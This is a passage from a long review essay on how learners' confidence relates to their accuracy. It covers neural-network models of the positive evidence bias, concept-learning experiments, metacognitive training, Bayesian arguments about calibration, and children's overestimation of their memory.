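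Each network had two outputs. One named what was in a picture, such as a handwritten 7, and the other gave the probability that this answer was right. During training, the target for the probability was 1 when the answer was right and 0 when it was wrong. If a network gets 70 out of 100 similar pictures right, the total penalty for missing these targets is smallest when it gives each picture a probability of 0.7. The training therefore favours probabilities that match accuracy, as the Brier score does with people. Nothing in the training favours giving more weight to evidence for the chosen answer than to evidence against it.

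The training digits varied in contrast (how strongly they stood out) and in noise (random speckle over the picture). Webb and colleagues tested 100 trained networks on faint digits with little speckle and on strong digits with a lot of it. They set the levels so that accuracy was about 55% for both, where guessing would give 10%. The networks' confidence was about five points higher for the strong, speckled digits. People show this same positive evidence bias with strong displays. The bias also appeared with photographs of objects, and in a task where networks learned from rewards and could opt out of deciding for a small guaranteed reward.

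Webb and colleagues then retrained the networks on different sets of digits and repeated the test.

| What varied in the training pictures | Confidence in strong, speckled digits compared with faint, clean ones |
|---|---|
| Contrast and noise, separately | 5 points higher |
| Contrast only | 27 points higher |
| Noise only | Lower |
| Contrast and noise, in a fixed ratio | No reliable difference |

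If only contrast varies, higher-contrast digits are easier to read, so contrast predicts very well whether an answer is right, and confidence comes to follow it. If only noise varies, the amount of speckle predicts accuracy instead, and cleaner digits get higher confidence. For any given set of pictures, the networks whose confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones were generally those trained on that kind of picture.

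The same thing could happen to the student. Suppose she has always got 90% of vivid pictures and 60% of faint ones right, and states exactly those probabilities, so she is perfectly calibrated. An experimenter then blurs the vivid pictures and sharpens the faint ones until she gets 75% of each kind right. If she keeps stating the same probabilities, she is now overconfident by 15 points on the vivid pictures and underconfident by 15 on the faint ones. To the experimenter she seems to follow a crude rule of being more confident about vivid pictures. In a sense she does, but that rule accurately reflects her past experience.

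A learned strategy can be hard to tell from the response-congruent rule, which counts only the evidence for the chosen answer. Webb and colleagues laid two digits over each other at many combinations of contrast and compared three explanations of neural networks' confidence. The balance-of-evidence rule accounted for 42% of the variation and the response-congruent rule for 82%. The best possible strategy for the training pictures, which they estimated by compressing each picture to two numbers, accounted for 89%, almost as much as any explanation could. A study of people could easily miss the difference between 82% and 89%, because their ratings are less consistent.

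### What a resemblance to people shows

The network results show that a learner can acquire the bias without a built-in rule of thumb, but not that people acquired it the same way, since such a rule would also produce it. The networks' training was also unusual, because each of the tens of thousands of pictures came with the right answer. People do find out whether they have seen a cup correctly when they reach for it, but nobody has recorded how often they get such feedback or how much they learn from it.

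Networks resemble people in some ways beyond the bias. People with damage to the first visual area of the brain can have blindsight, in which they identify things in a part of their view where they feel blind but say they are only guessing. When Webb and colleagues weakened the signals in a network's first layer, it still identified many digits correctly, but its confidence fell and no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Damage to certain other brain regions impairs people's confidence but not their decisions, but damaging a late layer of the network did not reproduce this effect.

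Webb and colleagues also cite some evidence from people, an experiment by Brian Maniscalco and colleagues on a related effect in which people's confidence becomes a worse guide to whether they are right as their accuracy improves. The effect largely disappeared when people got feedback on how useful their confidence ratings were. If their confidence followed a fixed rule of thumb, it should not have changed so easily.

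Networks can also show the bias without any special training in confidence. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Shekhar and Rahnev trained three network designs to judge which way striped patterns tilted, and took the strength of the final output as confidence. In all three designs and all three tasks, confidence rose with the strength of the display although accuracy stayed near 70%. Inside the networks, stronger displays moved the evidence for the two answers further apart and scattered it more widely, so more of the evidence was extreme and confidence rose. Variance neglect is thought to work the same way in people.

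Shekhar and Rahnev's study may conflict with Webb's explanation less than it seems to. Their networks never had to predict whether they were right, but the usual way of training a network to choose between two answers already pushes its output towards the probability of each. Training their networks on patterns that vary only in noise could test this. If the bias reversed, as it did in Webb's networks, the training pictures would explain both results. Shekhar and Rahnev's networks were not a good model of calibration, since their average confidence was mostly above 90%, but the bias remained after a standard correction for this.

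A later study by Shekhar and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that people's confidence works like a standard network's. The study tested seven rules for computing a network's confidence on handwritten digits. Softmax, the usual method in machine learning, scales the evidence for each answer against the evidence for all the others, and it was the second-worst match to people's ratings. Even under the best rule, the network's average confidence on a four-point scale fell only from 3.49 on easy digits to 3.26 on hard ones, while people's fell from 3.50 to 3.14.

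It would also take people a very long time to learn the probability of being right for every kind of case. A person who distinguished 20 strengths of evidence and 20 speeds of decision would face 400 combinations, and ten tries at each would take 4,000 answers with known results. Le Denmat, Verguts and Desender (2024), in *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, propose that people instead learn an approximation with only two adjustable quantities, their estimate of how reliable the evidence is and a general tendency towards high or low confidence. The model fitted people's choices, response times and confidence ratings together. On this view, a beginner could be overconfident because she is using an estimate of reliability carried over from something she is better at.

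### Considering more answers than the test allows

A person's confidence also depends on which answers she considers possible. When the student has only rook and crow in mind, what matters is the lead of one over the other. But *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* argues that people in experiments may have other possibilities in mind even when the experimenter offers only two. Bayes' rule then gives each possibility a weight that grows with its evidence:

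weight = e^(average lead × evidence score ÷ noise variance)

confidence = weight of the chosen answer ÷ total weight of all the answers considered

The table shows this for the two birds from the earlier example, where the average lead is 2 points and the noise variance is 4. Suppose the student also considers eight other species, each of which scores 2 points for both birds.

| | Rook 5, crow 3 | Rook 9, crow 7 |
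|---|---|---|
| Considers only rook and crow | 73% | 73% |
| Considers eight other species too | 32% | 62% |

The rook leads the crow by 2 points in both cases, but when the student considers ten species she is much surer of the second bird, because strong evidence for a rook also rules out the jackdaw and the blackbird. She follows Bayes' rule exactly and still shows the positive evidence bias. *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* also reports a test of this idea in Webb's networks, which learned to recognise two to ten different digits. The more digits a network had learned, the larger its bias.

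This explanation has an advantage over one based only on past pictures. When people had to choose the circle with fewer dots instead of the one with more, their bias reversed at once, whereas a network like Webb's would presumably need retraining to do the same.

Considering more possible answers lowers confidence in each of them, so it doesn't explain overconfidence. A student who considers ten species and says 32% in a test that offers only rook and crow is underconfident. On a country walk, where the bird could be any of the ten, 32% would be right, and a beginner who has heard only of rooks and crows would say 73%, which is too high. Some of a beginner's overconfidence may come from not knowing what else the answer could be.

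### Certainty from the last five answers

None of these explanations requires the student to remember how she has been doing. Martí, Mollica and colleagues (2018), in *Certainty Is Primarily Determined by Past Performance During Concept Learning*, tested whether people base their certainty on that memory. In the study, 552 online participants tried to work out the meaning of an invented word, "daxxy", from 24 examples. Each time, they saw a coloured shape, judged whether it was daxxy, learned the right answer and said whether they were certain that they knew what the word meant. The hidden rule could be as simple as "red" or as complicated as "red or small, but not both".

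Martí and colleagues compared the participants with an ideal learner, a computer model that calculates how probable each possible rule is after every example. The model predicted people's accuracy fairly well, but their certainty less well. The best single predictor of certainty was the share of a person's last five answers that were right, which accounted for 58% of the variation in average certainty. The ideal learner's uncertainty about the rule predicted certainty especially badly, though it seems the most natural thing for certainty to reflect.

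People's certainty also depended on their total number of right answers. Among people with the same total, those who had seen more examples were less certain. This fits the idea that people track their accuracy, because 12 right out of 14 is a better record than 12 out of 20. But in the disease experiments, confidence curves were nearly identical whether people did better or worse. Feedback may explain the difference. Every "daxxy" answer followed strictly from the rule, so an error proved that a theory was wrong, while in the disease task even the best theory failed on many patients.

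Relying on the last five answers can be sensible. Someone who works out the rule on the nineteenth example has good reason to disregard her earlier errors. Martí told ZME Science that people could get their first 19 guesses wrong and still feel very confident if they got the last five right, and called this a poor way to arrive at the truth. But five answers is a small sample. A person who guesses at random on all 24 yes-or-no examples has a 30% chance of getting five in a row right at some point. If she then becomes certain and stays certain, she will be wrong.

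Something like this may have happened with the hardest rules. Certainty rose even where accuracy stayed around 50%, though it reached high levels only for rules that people had learned. Martí and colleagues suggest that the rise reflects overconfidence, but its size can't be calculated because participants reported only whether they were certain, not how certain they were.

A second experiment removed the feedback. Another 577 people saw all eight shapes at once, each already labelled as daxxy or not, and said whether they were certain of the rule before labelling the shapes themselves. Their later scores predicted their certainty better than the ideal learner did. Martí and colleagues treat this as further evidence that people base their certainty on their own performance, but these people had not yet labelled any shapes when they stated their certainty. The result shows that people who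 had understood the rule tended to know that they had, which could come from any sensible way of judging one's understanding.

In a third version, 536 people were asked "Are you certain you're right?" after each answer. Recent accuracy, now counting the current answer, accounted for 70% of the variation in average certainty. The ideal learner's uncertainty about which shapes were daxxy accounted for 61%, so people's confidence in single answers was fairly close to an ideal learner's.

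### From single answers to a view of one's ability

Learners often get no feedback. A person who practises French from a book may go for weeks without anyone telling her what she got wrong. She can still use her confidence in each sentence to judge how well she is doing overall, and *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* shows how well this works.

In the first of three experiments, 29 people judged which of two boxes held more dots. Each short block mixed two versions of the task. Either both were equally difficult, or one was easy (people got 85% right) and the other hard (67%). Sometimes only one version gave feedback after each answer. At the end of the block, people chose the version they thought they had done better on, and their bonus depended on how well they had done on that version.

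Without feedback, people still chose the easy version much more often than the hard one, so they had some idea of how they were doing. But they rated their performance lower without feedback than with it, although they did equally well. When only the hard version had feedback, people chose it more often, by 28 percentage points. Being told they were right two thirds of the time apparently influenced them more than their own sense of being right more often than that.

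People may prefer to bet on a task when they know how they have done on it. The researchers doubt this is the whole reason, because people also gave lower ratings to the tasks without feedback when they weren't betting. The underestimate is measured against the ratings with feedback, so it doesn't show that people who learn alone are underconfident by any particular amount.

In the third experiment, 46 people rated their confidence in each answer on the tasks without feedback. Their average confidence was a better predictor of which task they would choose than their accuracy was. Without feedback, then, errors in a learner's local confidence carry over into her global confidence. If she is 80% sure of sentences that she gets right 60% of the time, she will probably overrate her French, and practice alone may not correct her. In the second experiment, the longer people practised with feedback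 on both tasks, the better they could tell which one they were good at, but longer practice without feedback made no difference.

### Knowing the options and choosing between them

Practice can also raise confidence when people mistake knowing their options well for knowing which one is better. Researchers who study how people learn from rewards distinguish confidence in what an option is worth from confidence in having chosen the better option. Suppose a gambler plays two slot machines whose payouts vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 10. After four plays on each, one has paid an average of 40 and the other 55. She has only a rough idea of what either machine pays on average, but the second is about 98% likely to be better. After 100 plays on each of two other machines, the averages are 50 and 51. She knows what these machines pay much more precisely, but has only a 76%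 chance of picking the better one.

In experiments of this kind, people's confidence in a choice depends mostly on how likely it is to be right, but many people also become more confident as they get to know the options. Their confidence in wrong choices then grows with practice, whereas a Bayesian's would fall. In this way, the student's confidence could grow even when her accuracy didn't, if she came to know rooks and crows so well that she felt sure of every identification, including those of birds too far away to tell apart.

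### Does practice improve confidence judgements?

If people learn how to judge their own answers, they should get better at it with practice. In *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*, people with no previous training spent three sessions judging which way a field of dots was moving. As they practised, they needed fewer of the dots to move together to see the direction, and fewer to feel sure of it. Confidence and accuracy rose together (a correlation of .60). But their metacognitive sensitivity, or how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, did not change significantly from session to session.

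In *Improving metacognitive ability with practice*, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2024) suspected that the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency, which adjusts sensitivity for skill, was too insensitive to detect improvement. They simulated people whose metacognition changed by known amounts, then calculated how much this measure changed between the first and last quarters of the trials. Its correlation with the true change was −.01. Their own method, which allows metacognitive ability to change from trial to trial, achieved a correlation of .77. But the simulated people followed the same model that the new method assumes, which gave it an advantage it may not have with real people.

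The method estimates meta-uncertainty, or how much a person's estimate of the reliability of her own impressions varies. The student who should be 73% sure of her rook will say 88% on a day when she estimates the noise variance as 2 instead of 4, and 62% on a day when she estimates it as 8. As her estimates become more stable, her confidence better indicates which of her answers are right.

Forty-six people each took part in one of six experiments. They classified a picture and said whether their confidence was high or low. High confidence earned more than low confidence if the answer was right, but brought a penalty if it was wrong. In the table, a negative number means that meta-uncertainty fell, so the person's confidence judgements improved.

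| Task | When people learned what they had earned | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt, six levels of contrast | After every answer | −4.90 |
| Tilt, two levels of contrast | After every answer | −0.59 (not significant) |
| Tilt, six levels of contrast | After every 50 answers | −1.19 |
| Tilt, six levels of contrast | Never | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Tilt of noisy patterns | After every answer | −1.19 |
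| Type of texture | After every answer | −1.20 |

Boundy-Singer and colleagues conclude that people improve most when judging their confidence is difficult and they get feedback at once. The difference between −4.90 and −0.11 supports this, though each experiment had only about eight people. The other rows fit the conclusion less well. They call the improvement weak when people got feedback every 50 answers, but it was as large as in the last two experiments, which they count as evidence that learning to judge one's confidence extends to other tasks. The difference between six and two levels of contrast was not statistically significant. They note that earlier attempts to train metacognition had inconsistent results.

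The two studies therefore don't contradict each other as plainly as their conclusions suggest. The dot-motion study may have missed a real improvement, or its participants may have lacked the kind of feedback that produces one. Neither study shows that practice removes overconfidence. A person's estimate of her own reliability can become steady but remain too high, which would leave her overconfident by the same amount every time. The feedback in Boundy-Singer's experiments was also unusual because it penalized misplaced confidence after every answer, a penalty chess players and truckers never face.

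### What a beginner's confidence curve should look like

If confidence on a new task comes from old habits of interpreting evidence, a beginner's confidence curve should depend on how the task looks and feels. If it comes from results, the curve should follow the share of recent answers she got right. The table shows where the two ideas differ.

| | Confidence from past experience | Confidence from results on the task |
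|---|---|---|
| Before any answers | Depends on how clear and familiar the task seems | Near the guessing rate |
| After a few answers | Rises as soon as the task feels easy | Rises or falls with streaks |
| A harder version that looks the same | Nearly the same curve | A lower curve |
| Practice without feedback | Little correction | No results to learn from |
| Long practice with feedback | Corrected slowly, if at all | Soon close to accuracy |

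The disease experiments match parts of both columns. People's confidence started at about the right level, as it should for someone without results, but then rose almost regardless of how well they were doing. The "daxxy" experiments and the truckers fit the right-hand column better, though the truckers learned too slowly from their records.

A learner could also combine the two by treating her old experience as a number of earlier results. Suppose a beginner's habits lead her to expect to be right 80% of the time on a task like this, and she trusts them as much as she would trust 50 answers. If she then gets 60% of 60 patients right, her confidence will be (50 × 80 + 60 × 60) / 110 = 69%. She is still overconfident by 9 points, but the gap has been shrinking since the first patient. This could explain a gap that lasts, but not one that grows, as Park thinks it did in the disease experiments.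 For the gap to grow, something else has to push confidence up as people practise, such as faster answers or a growing familiarity with the options.

An experiment could separate the two influences by giving people different training before the same task. For a week, half the participants would practice on pictures in which only contrast varied, and the other half on pictures in which only noise varied, as in Webb's networks. Both groups would then learn to tell apart two new kinds of picture, with feedback after each answer. If the groups were equally accurate at the start but differed in confidence, the week's training would be the cause. The number of trials before their confidence became equal would measure how quickly results on a task replace old habits.

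## Would a rational learner's confidence always match accuracy?

A learner who combines old habits with new results, as in the example of the 60 patients, can weigh all her evidence correctly and still be overconfident. Many psychologists would call this an error. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, for example, wrote in 1996 that "subjective probability judgments should be calibrated". The philosopher Kevin Dorst disagrees, arguing in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023) that we should often expect rational people to be miscalibrated.

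### The case for calibration

Confidence matters because people act on it. The statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price they would consider fair for a bet on it. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer should be willing to pay 80p for a ticket that pays £1 if the answer is right. If only 60% of such answers are right, she loses 20p a ticket on average. Similarly, a student who stops revising each topic once she is 80% sure of it will stop too early if she is overconfident.

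Scoring rules such as the Brier score reward people for stating the probability they really believe, and they also penalise beliefs that don't fit together. Suppose a student knows that a bird is either a rook or a crow, but says it is 70% likely to be a rook and 50% likely to be a crow. Her total penalty for the two statements is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if the bird is a rook and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if it is a crow. Had she said 60% and 40%, the penalties would have been lower, at 0.32 and 0.72. Probabilities that obey the laws of probability are called coherent, and any incoherent set can be replaced by a coherent one that gets a lower penalty whatever happens.

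A coherent person's 80% answers won't necessarily be right 80% of the time. But Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent person must expect this in the long run, provided they learn the result of each forecast before making the next. The basic reason is that someone who gives 80% to each of 100 answers expects 80 of them to be right. If they expected only 60, they would have to lower their confidence in some of the answers.

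Dawid's theorem covers much more than the overall average. If a forecaster states the chance of rain every day, the theorem applies to any set of days chosen without looking at whether it rained, such as every Monday or every day with a forecast near 30%. The forecaster must be certain that, as the days in the set add up, the average forecast and the share of rainy days will converge. The choice can't depend on the outcome, because anyone could then pick only the dry days, and the share of rainy days would be zero whatever the forecasts were.

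Dawid's theorem is about what forecasters expect of themselves, and they may be wrong. In a comment on Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane imagined someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one. That person's beliefs are coherent but would be proved wrong within days.

Dawid was also troubled that, under the theorem, a coherent forecaster must give zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, however bad their record. Suppose it rains on only 20% of the days for which they say 30%. Switching to 20% would make them incoherent, because their 30% should already have taken that record into account. Dawid thought that forecasters should make the change anyway, treating their own probabilities as tentatively as they would treat a statistical model. That seems right for a learner, who has little reason to assume that they have weighed their record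 properly.

Some critics deny that long-run frequencies are relevant at all. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that these frequencies have no bearing on whether a person gave the right probability to any particular event, and treats calibration as a property of all of a person's opinions taken together.

### A test that may be easy or hard

Dawid's result depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) reviewed the case without feedback in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. In that case, a coherent person expects to be well calibrated on a set of similar questions only if she regards them as independent, meaning that learning whether she got one right would tell her nothing about the others. Questions on the same test are rarely independent in this sense, because a low score on the first half suggests a low score on the second.

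Suppose a learner is about to take a long test with four options per question. The test is equally likely to be easy, in which case she will get 80% right, or hard, in which case she will get 40% right. She can't tell which it is, and she gets no feedback until the end. Her chance of getting any one question right is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%, so she should be 60% confident in each answer.

| | Accuracy | Rational confidence | Overconfidence |
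|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Easy test | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
| Average over both | 60% | 60% | 0 |

She knows before she starts that she will be 20 points out, though not in which direction. She can't improve matters by being more modest. If she always said 40%, she would be perfectly calibrated on hard tests but 40 points underconfident on easy ones, and her average Brier score would worsen from 0.24 to 0.28. (Always saying 80% would also give 0.28.)

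A researcher who gave her only the hard test would find her badly overconfident, and one who gave her both would find the hard–easy effect. Real tests usually offer some clue to their difficulty, which shrinks the effect without removing it. Suppose she correctly judges whether a test is hard or easy 82% of the time. Her confidence should then average 52% on hard tests and 68% on easy ones. It changes by about four points for every ten-point change in accuracy, much as it did for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained participants. The 82% was chosen to produce this match, so the match is not evidence that their participants were rational, but it does show that a hard–easy effect of that size need not be a mistake.

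### Dorst's rational test-takers

Dorst calls people "overconfident" only if they are surer than their evidence justifies. He calls them "over-calibrated" if their confidence exceeds their accuracy, which is what most researchers mean by overconfidence. He objects that researchers draw conclusions about rationality from the gap between confidence and accuracy without asking how large a gap a rational person would show.

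To estimate that gap, he simulates an expert, Bianca, who can read the bias of any coin from its markings. The coins land heads between 50% and 100% of the time, and her stated confidence in heads always equals the coin's bias. Over all the simulated tests, she is perfectly calibrated. But on tests where only 60% of the coins landed heads, her confidence averaged 72.7%, and on tests where 90% did, it averaged 77%. A test can have few heads because its coins were less biased, which Bianca can see, or because of bad luck, which she can't.

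Dorst compared this with how 200 American adults judged which of two large American cities had more people. He called a question easy if more than 75% of answers were right, and hard if fewer were.

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |

Sorting questions by the results exaggerates the effect, so Lichtenstein and Fischhoff fixed difficulty in advance. Dorst's simulation allows for the sorting, but people still did worse than a perfect Bianca would have. Their results were much closer to those of a Bianca whose stated confidence varies at random around the right figure, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Dorst calls such people rational on average. That seems generous, because a rational person who knew her judgements were this unsteady would move the extreme ones towards the middle.

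Even the unsteady Bianca almost never had luck as bad as the real participants had on the hard questions. Only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had 51.5% or fewer correct answers. Dorst therefore tried another model, in which people's evidence about a whole subject can be misleading. Someone with a wrong picture of American cities, like a pupil with an outdated geography textbook, will get many questions wrong together. This model fitted well with only half as much random variation, but Dorst thought of it after seeing the data and warns readers to treat it with caution.

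The bottom row of the table is harder to explain by luck. Dorst drew the questions at random from all pairs of the 20 largest cities, yet people were overconfident by 12 points overall. They may all have been misled in the same way, for instance by assuming that famous cities are large. If so, their confidence could have been reasonable, but we can't tell from the study whether that happened or people were simply too sure of themselves.

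The easy-or-hard example also applies to differences between people. If a strong student gets 80% right on a test, a weak one gets 40%, and neither has any idea how they compare, both should expect 60%. The weak student will overestimate herself and the strong one will underestimate himself. Dorst (2020) concluded in an earlier draft, *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, that we should expect the Dunning–Kruger pattern from rational people. Jansen's model, in which people reason correctly from poor evidence about their own answers, produces the pattern in a similar way.

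That explains why a rational group could show the pattern, but Kruger and Dunning's students had more evidence than this about their own ability. After years of having essays marked, a student with weak grammar has good reason to expect a below-average score. Dorst's argument is more convincing for a new task, where no one has past results to judge by. By 2023 he claimed only that his results support rational models of the pattern, and he referred readers to Jansen's later finding that low scorers adjust their self-estimates less.

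### What a rational beginner would do

A beginner is in much the same position as someone facing a test of unknown difficulty, except that she gets feedback. Suppose she finds out after every question whether she was right. Each right answer doubles the odds that the test is easy, because right answers are twice as common on easy tests (80% against 40%). Each wrong answer divides those odds by three, because wrong answers are three times as common on hard tests (60% against 20%). The table shows her average confidence on each kind of test if she follows Bayes' rule and her skill stays the same.

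| Answers marked so far | Confidence on hard tests (accuracy 40%) | Confidence on easy tests (accuracy 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 57% | 63% |
| 5 | 49% | 71% |
| 10 | 45% | 75% |
| 20 | 42% | 78% |
| 60 | 40% | 80% |

The two columns average 60% in every row, which is also her average accuracy. The same holds for any rational learner, including one whose skill is improving. At every trial, her confidence equals her accuracy when both are averaged over the tasks she should expect to meet. The two can differ on a single task that an experimenter picked for being unusually hard or noisy.

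A rational learner could therefore show something like a beginner's bubble. Suppose that, in her experience, half of all symptoms always indicate one disease and the other half are useless. The first three patients she sees with a rash all have disease A. An infallible symptom would always produce three matching cases, and a useless one would do so a quarter of the time, so the rash is now 80% likely to be infallible. Her confidence that the next patient with a rash has A should be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90%. If the experimenter has made every symptom useless, she will be right half the time and overconfident by 40 points, even though she reasoned correctly.

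Her confidence would drop to 50%, though, once the first patient with a rash and disease B proved that the sign isn't infallible. The symptoms of the invented diseases in Sanchez and Dunning's study may well have been less reliable than participants had reason to expect, which could excuse the early surge in their confidence. Overconfidence that remains or grows after participants have seen the right answer 60 times is harder to excuse.

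### Park's argument about lasting overconfidence

Park thinks the growing gap in the disease experiments is probably enough on its own to show that people were not following Bayes' rule. He cites Augenblick and Rabin (2021), who proved in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that when a Bayesian's beliefs change, she must on average become correspondingly more certain. Someone whose belief keeps swinging between 20% and 80% without settling is changing her mind too much for what she is learning.

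They measure movement by the squared change in a belief, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the belief. In the easy-or-hard example, the learner starts out 50% sure that the test is easy, so her uncertainty is 0.25. Her first answer has a 60% chance of being right, which would raise the belief to 67%, and a 40% chance of being wrong, which would lower it to 25%. The expected movement is 0.6 × 0.167² + 0.4 × 0.25² = 0.042. Her expected uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.208.

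This theorem doesn't establish Park's conclusion. Augenblick and Rabin compare how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty falls, whereas overconfidence is a gap between confidence and accuracy. Their test also requires people to state their belief about the same thing repeatedly, but in the disease experiments each confidence rating concerns a different patient. An experimenter could run the test by asking learners after every patient how likely they were to get at least seven of the final ten diagnoses right.

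Park argues more directly that a Bayesian who hasn't ruled out the truth in advance will almost certainly converge on it as results accumulate, so a gap between confidence and accuracy that never closes is inconsistent with Bayesian learning. But convergence may take more than 60 patients if the learner expects to improve.

Suppose she is 90% sure that her accuracy will climb steadily from 50% to 90% over the 60 patients, and gives a 10% chance to a climb to only 65%. The slower climb turns out to be the true one. Her early results hardly distinguish the two, because both begin at 50%. Typical results favour the slower climb by only 1.4 to 1 after 30 patients, about 3.5 to 1 after 45, and about 32 to 1 after 60. With these results, she is overconfident by about 6 points at patient 15, 11 at patient 30, 14 at patient 45 and 5 at patient 60. Her overconfidence grows for most of the experiment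 even though she always follows Bayes' rule.

So the gap between a rational learner's confidence and her accuracy could grow over 60 patients, but only if she had good reason to expect such fast progress. The rational explanation becomes less plausible the longer the gap keeps growing. The near-identical confidence curves that Park reports are a more serious problem for it, because rational learners who started with the same expectations and then got clearly different results should end up with different confidence.

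Strong expectations can't justify lasting overconfidence either. Suppose a learner expects to get 80% right and actually gets 60% of her first 60 answers right. For 15 points of overconfidence to be rational at that stage, she would have to give her expectation the same weight as 180 earlier results. That may be reasonable for someone who has spent years on similar tasks, but hardly for someone diagnosing diseases invented for the experiment.

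### When effort changes what people learn

In these examples the learner receives the same feedback whatever she believes about herself. Outside the laboratory, people who think they are good at something often try harder, and this can change how much their results tell them. Lemoine (2024), in *Rationally misplaced confidence*, shows that Bayesian learners can then be over- or underconfident on average for a long time. In his model,

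result = effort × ability + luck

and people choose more effort when they believe their ability is higher. Dividing the result by the effort gives an estimate of ability. If the amount of luck doesn't depend on effort, hard workers get a more precise estimate, because luck makes up less of their result.

Suppose every worker has an ability of 10 and initially believes so, but isn't sure. After one round of good or bad luck, half of them believe 12 and the other half 8, and each works as hard as their belief suggests. They then move their beliefs towards their next result by a fraction of the gap, which depends on how informative the result is. The fraction is a half for someone whose effort is 10. The table shows where each group ends up on average. In the lower two rows, the scatter that luck causes in results grows with the square of effort, so doubling effort quadruples it.

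| | Belief after first round | Fraction of the gap closed | Average belief after second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck unaffected by effort, lucky start | 12 | 59% | 10.8 |
| Luck unaffected by effort, unlucky start | 8 | 39% | 8.8 |
| Luck grows with effort, lucky start | 12 | 41% | 11.2 |
| Luck grows with effort, unlucky start | 8 | 61% | 9.2 |

When luck doesn't depend on effort, people who overestimate their ability work hard and soon discover their mistake, while those who underestimate it hold back and learn less. So the workers are slightly underconfident, with an average belief of 9.8. When working harder adds enough luck to the outcome, the average is 10.2, because overconfident workers can blame poor results on chance with some justification. Lemoine proves that such a bias can last arbitrarily long and vanishes only in the limit of endless experience. He adds that a manager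 could exploit it by giving vaguer feedback to people who work harder. Employees would become overconfident on average even if they knew about the scheme, because applying Bayes' rule to the feedback they got would still be the best they could do.

The bias depends on people's initial beliefs. In the example, everyone initially guesses their ability correctly but is unsure of the guess. If workers' real abilities had the same distribution as their initial beliefs, overestimates and underestimates would cancel out on average, for the same reason as with the easy and hard tests.

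Lemoine argues that his model fits Hoffman and Burks's truckers, who remained overconfident for two years. The model fits only if luck plays a larger part in the mileage of drivers who try harder, and nobody measured the drivers' effort. The truckers were also most overconfident at the start. Lemoine's mechanism works while people learn, so it might help explain why their overconfidence shrank so slowly, but not why it was so large at first.

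### When a gap does show irrationality

In Dorst's view, a gap between confidence and accuracy in a calibration study is evidence of irrationality if two conditions hold. First, researchers must have no information about the answers that would lead them to distrust a rational person's confidence. Second, one wrong answer must not make other wrong answers more likely, except by suggesting that the person was too confident.

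He illustrates this with someone who gave 50 answers at 80% confidence and got 70% of them right. Suppose a researcher initially thought it 37.5% likely that the person's evidence justified less than 75% confidence on average. If both conditions hold, the result should raise this probability to 78%. But if the researcher also learns that the test was unexpectedly hard, so that even well-judged 80% answers would be right only 70% of the time, the same result should lower the probability from 37.5% to 22%.

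Learners' overconfidence is stronger evidence of irrationality if the task is typical of those they had reason to expect, if they know how hard it is, and if they have had enough clear feedback to outweigh a reasonable first guess. The early bubble of overconfidence in the disease experiments meets few of these conditions. The truckers meet more of them, because they forecast the same quantity every week and saw the result. The chess players meet them more fully still, because they had a published rating and nearly 19 years of games.

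Telling people how hard a test is should restore the link between rationality and calibration, and Dorst thinks all calibration studies should do this. Some already have and still found poor calibration. He replies that people may have misleading evidence about how much weight to give this information. That is possible, but if misleading evidence can explain any result, no calibration study could count against rationality.

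An experiment can avoid much of this difficulty by controlling what learners should expect. The experimenter would describe two tasks to the learners, say how accurate people usually become at each, and toss a coin in front of them to decide which one they get, without revealing the result. They would then learn the task with feedback after every answer. A rational learner might be overconfident on the harder task and underconfident on the easier one, but averaged over the two, confidence should match accuracy from the first trial to the last. If learners were still overconfident on average, neither the choice of task nor bad luck could explain it.

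## Does overconfidence help or harm a learner?

A learner's overconfidence can help or harm her whether or not it is rational. She might have sensible reasons to expect an easy test, and so not revise, and fail. Someone else might overrate himself for no reason and still benefit because his confidence leads him to practise more.

Overconfidence could plausibly increase or decrease a learner's effort. Suppose a student thinks an hour of study will teach her 20 French words, when it will teach her 10. If she wants to learn as many words as she can, the belief makes each hour look more worthwhile, and she may study longer. If she needs 60 words for a test, she will set aside three hours instead of six. The claim that overconfidence helps children depends on the first effect, and the claim that it makes students stop too soon depends on the second.

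### Children who expect to remember more

Young children usually predict that they will remember more than they do. Shin, Bjorklund and Beck (2007) argued in *The adaptive nature of children's overestimation in a strategic memory task* that this is good for them, perhaps because it keeps them trying. They gave kindergarten, first-grade and third-grade children several lists to memorise and asked them before each one how many items they would recall. They divided the children into two groups by how much they had overestimated on the first two lists, then compared recall on those lists with recall on the fourth and fifth. In every grade, the children who had overestimated more improved more, or declined less. But the two groups mostly didn't differ in how their use of memory strategies changed, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the confident children were working harder.

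This method uses each child's early recall twice, to measure overestimation and to set the starting point for measuring progress. Suppose every child remembers seven words on average and predicts ten. Luck adds or subtracts one word on the early lists, and tiredness lowers everyone's recall by two words by the end.

| | Unlucky at first | Lucky at first |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 10 | 10 |
| Early recall | 6 | 8 |
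| Overestimate | 4 | 2 |
| Later recall | 5 | 5 |
| Change in recall | −1 | −3 |

Regression to the mean, as in the Dunning–Kruger plots, makes the more overconfident child seem to hold up better, although the two children are equally able and equally tired.

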